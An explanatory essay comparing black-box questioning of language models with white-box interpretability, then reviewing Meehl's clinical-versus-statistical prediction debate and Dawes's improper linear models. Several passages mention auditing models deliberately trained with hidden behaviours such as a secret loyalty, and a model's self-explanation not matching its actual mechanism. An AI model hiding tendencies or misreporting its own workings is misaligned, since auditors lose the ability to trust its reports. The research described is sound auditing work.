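# When asking a language model is as informative as looking inside it

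## What is the difference between questioning a model and looking inside it?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Black-box questioning studies a model using only its outputs, while white-box interpretability uses the numbers the model stores and computes to produce those outputs. Anyone with a chat window can question a model, but looking inside requires a copy of the model or help from the company that owns it, and usually some specialist training. It is therefore useful to know when questioning is as informative as looking inside, and that depends heavily on what the researcher wants to find out.

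### From text in to text out

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every list using the lists for earlier tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

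At the end of the stack, the model turns the list at the final token, h, into a score for each token i in the vocabulary. It computes the score, s_i = w_i · h, by multiplying each number in h by a learned weight and adding up the results. The probability of token i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j, so that the probabilities add up to one. Software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

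Training fixes the model's weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The lists of numbers that the model computes for a particular text are its activations. Anthropic's explainer *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Researchers can also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some earlier number changed slightly. White-box methods use weights, activations and gradients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as being able to send the model inputs and observe its outputs without being able to inspect any of these.

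### Ways of questioning

The simplest method is to ask the model under study (the target model) what it would do, or whether it has any unusual habits. The model generates its reply token by token, as it does any other text, so researchers need to check separately whether the reply is true.

A follow-up question is asked after the model has acted, while the exchange is still in its context. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) consider asking a model at the end of a safety test whether the preceding transcript came from an evaluation. They caution that the model may combine clues when questioned that it had not combined while acting, and that the method relies on an honest answer.

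The same prompt can give different answers because software picks tokens at random, so a researcher can sample many answers and count how often a behaviour appears. If a model refuses a request 30 times in 100, its refusal rate is about 30 percent, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Counting works badly for rare behaviour, because something that happens once in a thousand answers has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of a hundred.

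In prefilling, the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes prefilling among its tools because it can draw out responses that the model would otherwise avoid. In a related method, the model completes the user's message instead, which might begin "The secret is". Researchers use "elicitation" for all such efforts to get a model to show or state what it knows, can do or tends to do.

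Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can read this chain of thought. It may show, for instance, that a model failed a task because it declined to do it rather than because it was unable to.

The last method is to change the prompt to test a guess, which turns questioning into an experiment. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that this is behavioural science and deserves the same respect as work on a model's internals. One of their examples is shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with others. This suggests that the model relied more on familiarity with examples than on a general procedure, and the researchers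 found the pattern without looking inside the model. Changing a single word can also test a guess. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not the cause.

### Ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In its simplest form, it computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and classifies the property as present when the result exceeds a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks.

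The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns a list into next-token probabilities, to the list at an earlier layer. This gives a rough picture of which words already have high probability partway through the model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, typically from the texts that activate it most.

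Gradient attribution scores each part of the input by how much a small change in it would change the output. Researchers also apply it to features inside the model. *ADAG* (2026) uses it this way to trace a circuit, the part of the model's computation that is relevant to a given output. The resulting map is called an attribution graph.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. They often compute it as the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as an honest and a dishonest reply. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), audits with these vectors often indicated substantial bias in a model's predictions, even where testing only its inputs and outputs showed little.

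Activation-to-text tools are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents models that take in activations along with a question and answer the question. A natural language autoencoder needs no question. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions can still be wrong, and some mention details that were never in the input text.

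### A blurred border

Output probabilities don't fit neatly under either questioning a model or looking inside it. The model produces them, but most users see only the chosen tokens. Holtzman and Tan count them as part of prompting. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes them as "grey-box" access, a middle level that also includes a limited view of activations. Full access to activations and gradients counts as white-box. The term "grey-box" is a poor guide to what an investigator could see, because its meaning varies between papers. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs someone else's model and cannot see its internals.

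More access to a model does not always help much. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) compares methods for finding out whether a collection of texts was in a model's training data, using 11 open models whose training data is known. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a collection from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. A method that used only generated text scored 0.952, while a strong rival that used the model's probabilities scored 0.961. Three older methods that also used the probabilities scored between 0.585 and 0.759.

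Some tools combine the two approaches. One example is the introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Introspection Adapters*). Attaching one requires access to the model's weights, but the output is a description in the model's own words.

### Three things that "understanding" can mean

A researcher who claims to understand a model's behaviour may be able to predict its outputs on new inputs, identify a hidden tendency, or describe the mechanism that produces the outputs. These achievements can be very different from one another.

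A bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loan applications. An analyst asks the model how it decides, and it replies that it approves applicants whose debt repayments take up less than 40 percent of their income. The analyst applies this rule to 1,000 new applications and correctly predicts the model's decision in 970 of them. But suppose the model actually ignores debt and decides by the applicant's postcode. People in the town's richer postcodes have lighter debts, so the two rules nearly always agree. The model's reply is therefore useful for predicting its decisions, but it is not a faithful explanation, meaning a correct account of what produced the output.

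The analyst could discover this without opening the model, by changing the postcode and the figures separately and seeing that only the postcode affects the decision. The experiment doesn't show how the model gets from a postcode to a refusal. It might recall local house prices or associate the postcode with an ethnic group. More prompts could narrow this down, but the direct way is to look for each idea in the activations, suppress it and see whether the decision changes. A probe would not be enough, because it might read the debt ratio accurately from the activations even if the model never uses that ratio.

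The model might also have a hidden tendency to refuse anyone who mentions having once sued a bank. If five applicants in 1,000 mention this, a rule that captured everything else about the model would still match at least 995 of its decisions in 1,000, so high accuracy is little evidence that no such tendency exists. Conversely, an auditor who found the tendency would have learned something important, even without knowing anything about the other 995 decisions or the circuit responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues test for this kind of understanding. They built 56 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. An investigator agent, a language model that independently uses tools to examine the target, then has to name the behaviour. It does not need to explain the mechanism and gets no credit for doing so.

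In real models, too, an account can predict the output correctly and still get the mechanism wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the sum while another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. Both accounts predict 95, so correct answers can't distinguish them, however many we collect, though the model's mistakes might.

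Holtzman and Tan divide the work between methods similarly, using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, how it does it, and how it is physically realised. In their view, prompting is strongest on the first level and the study of internals on the third, while both can contribute to the second. The loan example fits this view, since swapping postcodes narrows down the mechanism considerably but doesn't fully identify it.

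### What each method costs

Access is often the first obstacle to looking inside a model. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, but the companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations. One reason to restrict access, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients may help to recover some of the weights. They suggest letting evaluators run white-box tools on the developer's own servers. Outside evaluators also have little time. They had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for at least 20 business days in most cases.

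Questioning a model takes only the computing needed to generate a reply. The computing needed for white-box tools varies enormously. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and similar tools covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues needed far less for an activation oracle. It took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer type for one with 70 billion. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 such processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

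Looking inside a model usually takes more work than questioning it, but running a trained probe takes less, because the target model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a little arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes spotted cyberattack requests about as well as a prompted language model did, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. However, someone must first collect labelled examples, and probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones.

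More than anything else, tracing circuits has required skilled labour. In March 2025 Anthropic said it took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that such work has typically taken several researchers. Language models are starting to reduce this labour. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the slowest manual step, sorting a graph's features into meaningful groups. This can take a person one to two hours, and the model did it for between 5 and 60 cents a graph. On 100 questions of the form "what is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it found the intermediate idea (here, Texas) in 97. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about.

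Questioning a model also takes skill, though less obviously. No one can try every input, and Charnock and colleagues warn that black-box results depend on which elicitation techniques the evaluator uses. The analyst at the bank needed no special equipment to expose the postcode rule, but did have to think of swapping the postcodes.

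## What happened when psychologists compared expert judgement with simple formulas?

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over a similar choice between a laborious expert method and a simple one. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, set the terms of the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether clinicians or formulas better predict outcomes such as whether a person will pass a course, break parole or recover from an illness. A clinician would judge the facts about the person, such as test scores, a criminal record and interview notes, while a clerk would enter the same facts in a fixed formula.

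Sines (1970) quotes the book's cautious thesis. Meehl saw no convincing reason to assume that formulas and clinicians were equally suited to any given task, and he wanted clinicians to examine their own practice more critically.

### The early contests

One of the studies in Meehl's review followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term grades from their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, predicted the same grades using both of those numbers, further test scores, an eight-page form filled in by the student and a personal interview. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that the clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the women's grades and 0.45 with the men's, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. For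 the counsellors' predictions, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.35.

In a 1928 study of Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each parolee were favourable. When this count predicted success on parole, it was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists, who also left some cases undecided. Formulas like this one, which give every fact the same weight, often predict well.

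Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, rescored that exception as a tie because its published statistics were inflated.

Meehl did not think this settled the matter. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and few gave much information about how skilled their clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested a formula on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes the formula look more accurate than it would be on new people.

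### A formula that imitates the expert

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires knowing the outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could still help when the outcomes are unknown and it can only be fitted to an expert's judgements. The study used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

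Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they modelled. The average correlation with the diagnoses was only slightly higher, at 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Even when Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 72 percent of the comparisons.

This seems paradoxical, since the formula contains nothing except the psychologist's own way of weighing the scores. Goldberg explains it with an equation for the judge's accuracy:

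r_judge = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two sums. C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings, so it captures any insight of the judge's that a weighted sum can't express. The formula is itself a weighted sum, so its R_s is 1, the last term is zero, and its accuracy is G·R_e.

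For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Tiredness, distraction and changes of mind led the psychologists to depart from their own weights, which lowered accuracy by 23 percent, or about 0.07. Their extra insight was real, but it raised accuracy by only about 0.05. Specialists had expected this task to suit human judges because they believed that psychosis showed up in complicated patterns across the scores.

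Averaging also removes noise. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. A formula developed from actual diagnoses, which added three of the scores and subtracted two, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best individual psychologist.

### The record after 136 studies

Meehl returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in 1989, with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust. By then there were nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences, and the formula had equalled or beaten the experts in almost all of them.

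*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour in which clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes for the same people. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The paper took the median difference between the two methods as each study's result, and counted a clear win only when that difference was at least about as large as the one between 50 and 60 percent correct.

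By this standard, the formula won 63 studies, the clinicians won 8 and the other 65 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. Under other analyses of the data, the formula won substantially in as few as 33 percent of studies. Grove and Meehl found no profession or subject common to the clinicians' eight wins, and attributed them to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formulas. Training and experience made little difference. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners found a similar gap, with formulas 13 percent more accurate in its most rigorous group of studies.

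Nearly half of the 136 studies were ties, so the evidence shows that a cheap method usually does at least as well as experts and often does better, not that experts predict badly. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it costs less. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. Counting ties this way is fair when all anyone wants from the expert is a prediction.

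### Why formulas won, and why clinicians doubted it

A formula always gives the same answer from the same facts. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that this consistency is the important advantage, and that nonlinear formulas have it too. People also find it hard to judge how much weight each fact deserves. Meehl compared clinical prediction to guessing a supermarket bill by looking at the heap of shopping instead of letting the clerk add up the prices.

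Another problem is that clinicians often never learn what happened to the people they assessed, whereas a statistician fits a formula to recorded outcomes. But judges did much worse than a simple equal-weight formula even with feedback, in a 1965 experiment where Goldberg told them the correct diagnosis immediately after each of 861 profiles.

Many clinicians believed that they were forming a theory of the particular patient and working out from it what that patient would do, rather than adding up facts. According to Grove and Meehl, this takes a well-supported theory, access to its variables and instruments that measure them accurately, and no social science had any of these. A clinician who reasons from a theory must also guess what will happen to the patient between the prediction and the outcome. A formula fitted to past outcomes includes the average effect of such events.

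In 1986 Meehl listed other reasons for the resistance, including fear of losing work, professional pride, loyalty to theories and a feeling that equations treat people like laboratory rats. These may explain why clinicians disagreed, but they do not show that the clinicians were wrong. Grove and Meehl also answer 17 objections on their merits. A common one was that statistics describe groups and are irrelevant to a unique individual. They reply with the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose between a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six and another with five. The odds matter to that person even though there will be only one shot.

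They concede that a harder problem underlies the objection. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and the probability differs from group to group. Meehl's age of 75 and damaged heart valve raised his chance of dying within a year, but his walking five miles a day lowered it. No table can cover every combination of facts, since just ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups. Some facts will always be too rare for anyone to have put them in the formula.

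### The broken leg

In Meehl's famous example of such a fact, a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Any sensible person would ignore the formula. Each such fact is rare, but there may be so many different ones that together they affect a good number of cases. Clinicians argued that their judgement was useful in these cases.

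Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and the clinician disagrees with the formula in a fraction d of cases and is right in a fraction q of those. The two methods do equally well where they agree, so the clinician's overall accuracy exceeds the formula's by d(2q − 1), which is positive only if q is above one half. Since clinicians were not more accurate overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that their overrides tended to be wrong. In the many studies where the two methods tied, however, the arithmetic shows only that clinicians were right about half the time when they disagreed with the formula.

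Clinicians can be right to override a formula in some cases, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, and still do worse overall, because many of their disagreements with it are slips in weighing the usual facts. Suppose that a clinician and a formula disagree about 20 patients in 100. Four of these are true broken legs, and the clinician gets all four right. The other 16 are slips, of which 5 turn out right by chance. The clinician is then right about 9 of the 20 patients, and the formula about 11. The remedy would be to follow the formula except when the evidence against it is overwhelming. Grove and Meehl called this a very important question for research and knew of no study that had addressed it.

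In two studies, experts saw a formula's prediction and could depart from it. Meehl's book describes one by Melton, in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. The 1989 article in *Science* reports a study of diagnosing brain damage from intelligence tests. The formula was right in 83 percent of new cases and experienced clinicians in 58 percent. Clinicians who also saw the formula's result improved to 75 percent, but would have done better still by copying it. Neither study separates overrides based on a rare, decisive fact from ordinary second-guessing, so we can't learn from them how well experts handle true broken legs.

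### Were the contests fair?

The psychologist Robert Holt argued from the 1950s onwards that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. Researchers often asked clinicians to predict things they knew little about, such as college grades, from whatever information was in the file, while the people who built the formula had first studied which facts went with success. Holt called the clinicians' predictions in these studies "naive". A "sophisticated" clinician would first do the same research and choose which information to collect, then make a judgement.

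Grove and Meehl answer that this applies a double standard, because whatever clinicians learn from studying past cases can also go into the formula, which will then apply it every time. They add that most practising clinicians are naive in Holt's sense, so the contests did test the judgement that patients receive. That is a good reason to use the contests as a guide to hospital policy, but weaker support for a claim about the best that experts could do. Holt's complaint about the choice of information is a separate issue, since no method can make good predictions from the wrong facts.

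In *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), Jack Sawyer sorted 45 studies by how researchers had collected the evidence and how they had combined it. An interviewer's impression is evidence collected by human judgement, while a test score is collected mechanically. Either kind can go into a formula or be weighed informally by an expert. Formulas did at least as well as experts with both kinds of evidence, and the best results came from formulas that used the two together. Sawyer suggested that clinicians might contribute most by supplying ratings for a formula to combine.

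In an older study in Meehl's book, skilled readers of case files could judge the important features of a case but could not combine them into a prediction. They rated several fairly complex features of each case, and a crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with the outcome in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, their predictions were worthless and they did not even agree with one another. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) accordingly uses "clinical" and "statistical" only for ways of combining data, wherever the data come from.

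Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against the formula when the information included a clinical interview. The interview gave clinicians more information, but apparently did not make the evidence easier to weigh correctly.

### From patients to language models

Under Sawyer's distinction between collecting evidence and combining it, neither white-box interpretability nor black-box questioning corresponds to the clinician or the formula. A model's answers and its internals are both kinds of evidence, and a researcher can combine either kind by judgement or by rule. White-box interpretability does resemble the clinician in being expensive and taking expertise, and black-box questioning resembles the formula in being cheap. But it is just as plausible to match them the other way, because a conversation with a model resembles a clinical interview and a linear probe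 is a weighted sum.

| Evidence | Combined by judgement | Combined by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | An auditor talks to the model and forms an opinion | A script counts refusals in 100 samples and flags any rate above a fixed limit |
| Internals | A researcher reads the active SAE features and decides what the model is doing | A probe computes a weighted sum of activations and flags any result above a threshold |

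Like a human judge, an investigator agent weighs its evidence informally, and it can name the wrong behaviour even when it has the decisive clue. When a researcher asks the target model to predict or explain its own behaviour, the target both supplies the evidence and combines it, rather like a patient diagnosing their own illness. The researcher can accept the answer as the conclusion or weigh it with the other evidence.

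This is an analogy, and only experiments on models can show how far it holds. If it holds, a rule should do at least as well as a judge given the same evidence, whether that is the model's answers or its activations. Comparing an auditor who questions the model with a trained probe would not test this, because the two use different evidence and also combine it differently. If the probe did better, the reason might be only that it applies a consistent rule. To find out whether activations contain more useful information than answers, researchers would have to train the same kind of classifier on each.

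Auditing a language model may differ from Goldberg's task. He had 861 patients with known diagnoses, whereas an auditor may have a single model and be looking for a tendency that nobody has described, with no recorded outcomes to fit a rule to. Model organisms provide some known outcomes, but a rule fitted to them may fail on tendencies that arise by accident. Much interpretability work also involves finding out what to measure, and Goldberg thought that discovering new cues was a proper job for people even where formulas made the predictions.

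Researchers who study language models are also better placed than clinicians to predict from a theory. They can read every activation exactly, change one and run the model again, which no psychologist can do with a patient. Grove and Meehl set out requirements for theory-based prediction, and the main one these researchers lack is a well-supported theory of what the activations mean. The psychologists' results are therefore weaker evidence against expert judgement about language models than against clinical judgement.

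The broken-leg example may be the best argument for looking inside a model. Examining the internals of the loan model that refuses anyone who has ever sued a bank might reveal this exception before such an applicant came along. But Grove and Meehl point out that the hip cast justifies overriding the formula only because the injury is obvious and will almost certainly keep the person from going to the cinema. An SAE feature that someone has labelled "lawsuits" after reading a few texts meets neither condition. The case for overriding the formula is much stronger if suppressing the feature turns the refusals into approvals without changing other decisions.

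## Why do crude linear formulas predict so well?

The formulas that beat the clinicians did not need good weights. A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible. An improper linear model uses weights that are not optimal, such as equal weights, weights chosen to imitate an expert, or random weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes shows that improper models often predict better than experts, and sometimes better than models with fitted weights.

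### Random weights

In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, thought that a formula imitating an expert predicts better than the expert because it keeps the expert's sound principles and removes the inconsistency. If so, the expert's weights should also predict better than arbitrary ones. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes a test of this with 10,000 random formulas for each of several data sets. Each formula weighted every cue (a fact used for prediction) in the right direction, so that higher test scores predicted better grades, for example, but the size of each weight was random. On average, the random formulas did about as well as the imitations of experts or better, and Dawes wrote that he had been wrong about the earlier explanation.

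Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. These are the correlations with the outcome, as Dawes gives them in the 1979 paper:

| Outcome | Judges | Imitations of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois graduate students, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
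| The same grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

On new cases, which are the fairer test, equal weights did better than fitted ones for both groups of graduate students. The Illinois data had ten cues for only 90 students, and at Oregon the researchers fitted three weights to half of a sample of 111. Fitted weights did much better than equal ones on the psychiatric data, which had 11 cues and 861 patients. The judges' 0.19 for the faculty ratings is uncertain because it comes from only 23 students.

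Dawes suggested an improper model for predicting how well a married couple gets along, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In existing data on 42 couples in Missouri, one partner had recorded both. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with all 12 unhappy couples. In a follow-up with 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with self-rated happiness, although neither count was a statistically significant predictor alone. The correlation was 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas, perhaps because they rated their happiness after keeping the records.

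### The arithmetic

Suppose that we standardise each of k cues, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reverse any cue that goes down when the outcome goes up. Let r_i be the correlation of cue i with the outcome, known as its validity, and let c̄ be the average correlation between pairs of cues. The correlation of the equal-weight sum with the outcome is

R_equal = (r_1 + … + r_k) / √(k + k(k − 1)c̄)

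The square root is the standard deviation of the sum. The best possible weights are C⁻¹r, where r is the list of validities and C is the matrix of correlations between the cues. Multiplying by the inverse of C corrects for the overlap between cues. The best sum has the correlation

R_best = √(rᵀC⁻¹r)

which for two cues with correlation c is √((r_1² + r_2² − 2r_1r_2c) / (1 − c²)).

Suppose a university predicts students' university grades from their school grades, which correlate 0.4 with university grades, and an aptitude test, which correlates 0.3 with them. The two predictors correlate 0.3 with each other. Weighting them equally gives a prediction that correlates 0.7/√2.6, or 0.434, with university grades. The best weights, 0.34 for school grades and 0.20 for the test, raise the correlation to √(0.178/0.91), or 0.442. Equal weights therefore lower the correlation by only 0.008, even though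 the best formula gives school grades 1.7 times as much weight as the test. If the university accidentally swapped the two best weights, the correlation would still be 0.410.

Equal weights lose little accuracy because any weighted sum's correlation with the outcome equals R_best, the best sum's correlation with the outcome, multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. Here the equal-weight sum correlates 0.98 with the best sum, since both contain the same two cues. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, meaning that near the best weights, large changes in the weights barely change the predictions. The flat maximum also explains why experts' weights were no better than random ones, since both were close enough to the best.

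A formula with equal weights must predict better than random formulas do on average. Averaging many random formulas gives equal weights, and the average of several predictors that each correlate positively with the outcome correlates with it more strongly than the individual predictors do on average.

### When better weights are worth estimating

The university doesn't know the best weights and has to estimate them from past students. With records of 30 students, the estimated weight for the test has a standard error of about 0.18, almost as large as the true weight of 0.20. About one sample in seven would give the test a negative weight. For weights fitted to n cases, the expected correlation on new cases is roughly

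R_best × [1 − (k − 1)(1 − R_best²) / (2nR_best²)]

For the two cues this is 0.442 × (1 − 2.06/n). With 30 students it is about 0.41, which is worse than equal weights. The university would need about 110 students to match equal weights, and with unlimited data it would beat them by 0.008.

Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal weights. In the example, they need 55 per cue because the best weights are fairly similar and the outcome is hard to predict. They need fewer when the best weights differ more or the cues predict the outcome better.

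*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) argues that equal weights are nearly always good enough for prediction, however large the sample. With a single standardised cue, the loss of explained variance is the square of the error in its weight. If the true weight is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 1 percent of the variance. Wainer then gives a weight of 0.5 to each of k uncorrelated cues whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper puts the average loss at k/96 of the variance, but the correct figure is k/48, because the average squared error of each weight is 0.5²/12. For three cues, the loss is about 6 percent. The assumptions also limit the number of cues, because four uncorrelated cues with such weights would on average explain more than 100 percent of the variance.

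In the simulations in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies* (Newman, 1977), equal weights seldom predicted better than fitted weights. One simulation used three cues with validities of 0.47, 0.81 and 0.74. Weights fitted to 25 cases beat equal weights on new cases in 89 percent of trials, and weights fitted to 100 cases did so in 99 percent. Adding a lot of random error to the outcome reduced these figures to 16 and 84 percent. But with 25 cases and the added error, equal weights were only slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.65 compared with 0.67. Without the added error, the average squared error was 0.20 to 0.30 lower for fitted weights.

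That advantage is large because the cue with a validity of 0.47 adds almost nothing to the other two. By the formulas above, its best weight is about −0.05, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the others. An equal-weight sum of all three cues correlates 0.84 with the outcome, compared with 0.91 for the best sum. Without the weak cue, equal weights also reach 0.91. Wainer advised leaving out cues with very small weights, although identifying them takes either data or knowledge. Newman concluded that equal weights are rarely appropriate but should always be used as a baseline for more sophisticated models.

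### When crude weights fail

Getting a weight's sign wrong hurts prediction far more than getting its size wrong. If the university subtracted the test score instead of adding it, the correlation would fall from 0.434 to 0.085. Wainer therefore recommends discarding any cue whose direction is uncertain.

Equal weights can also fail when the cues conflict. Dawes praises a 1970s study that used equal weights to help the Denver police choose a bullet. Ballistics experts rated bullets on how well they stopped an attacker and how likely they were to injure people, and the researchers found one that was better than the standard bullet on both. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, uses the same study as a warning. Once inferior bullets are excluded, more stopping power usually means worse injuries. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first,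 whatever the weights. If stopping power deserved 70 percent of the weight, equal weights would choose a bullet with only 65 percent of the best one's value.

This is consistent with the arithmetic. When two cues have a strong negative correlation, they mostly cancel out when added, and what remains depends heavily on the exact weights. For example, if the correlation is −0.93 and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights capture only about an eighth of the variance in the true scores. McClelland argues that choosing the best option differs from predicting outcomes for everyone, because the options worth considering nearly always involve trade-offs.

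A linear formula can predict well even when cues interact, provided that each cue always points in the same direction. In the ellipse experiment, each ellipse's value was the sum of the pairwise products of its size, eccentricity and greyness, yet an equal-weight sum of the three cues correlated 0.97 with that value. Dawes adds that errors in measuring the cues blur sharp thresholds and make the best rule more nearly linear. But suppose that either of two drugs cures an infection, while taking both has no effect. If half the patients take each drug, independently of the other, neither drug correlates with recovery. No weighted sum of the two cues can then predict who recovers, though the simple rule that patients recover if they take exactly one drug predicts it perfectly.

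### Choosing the cues

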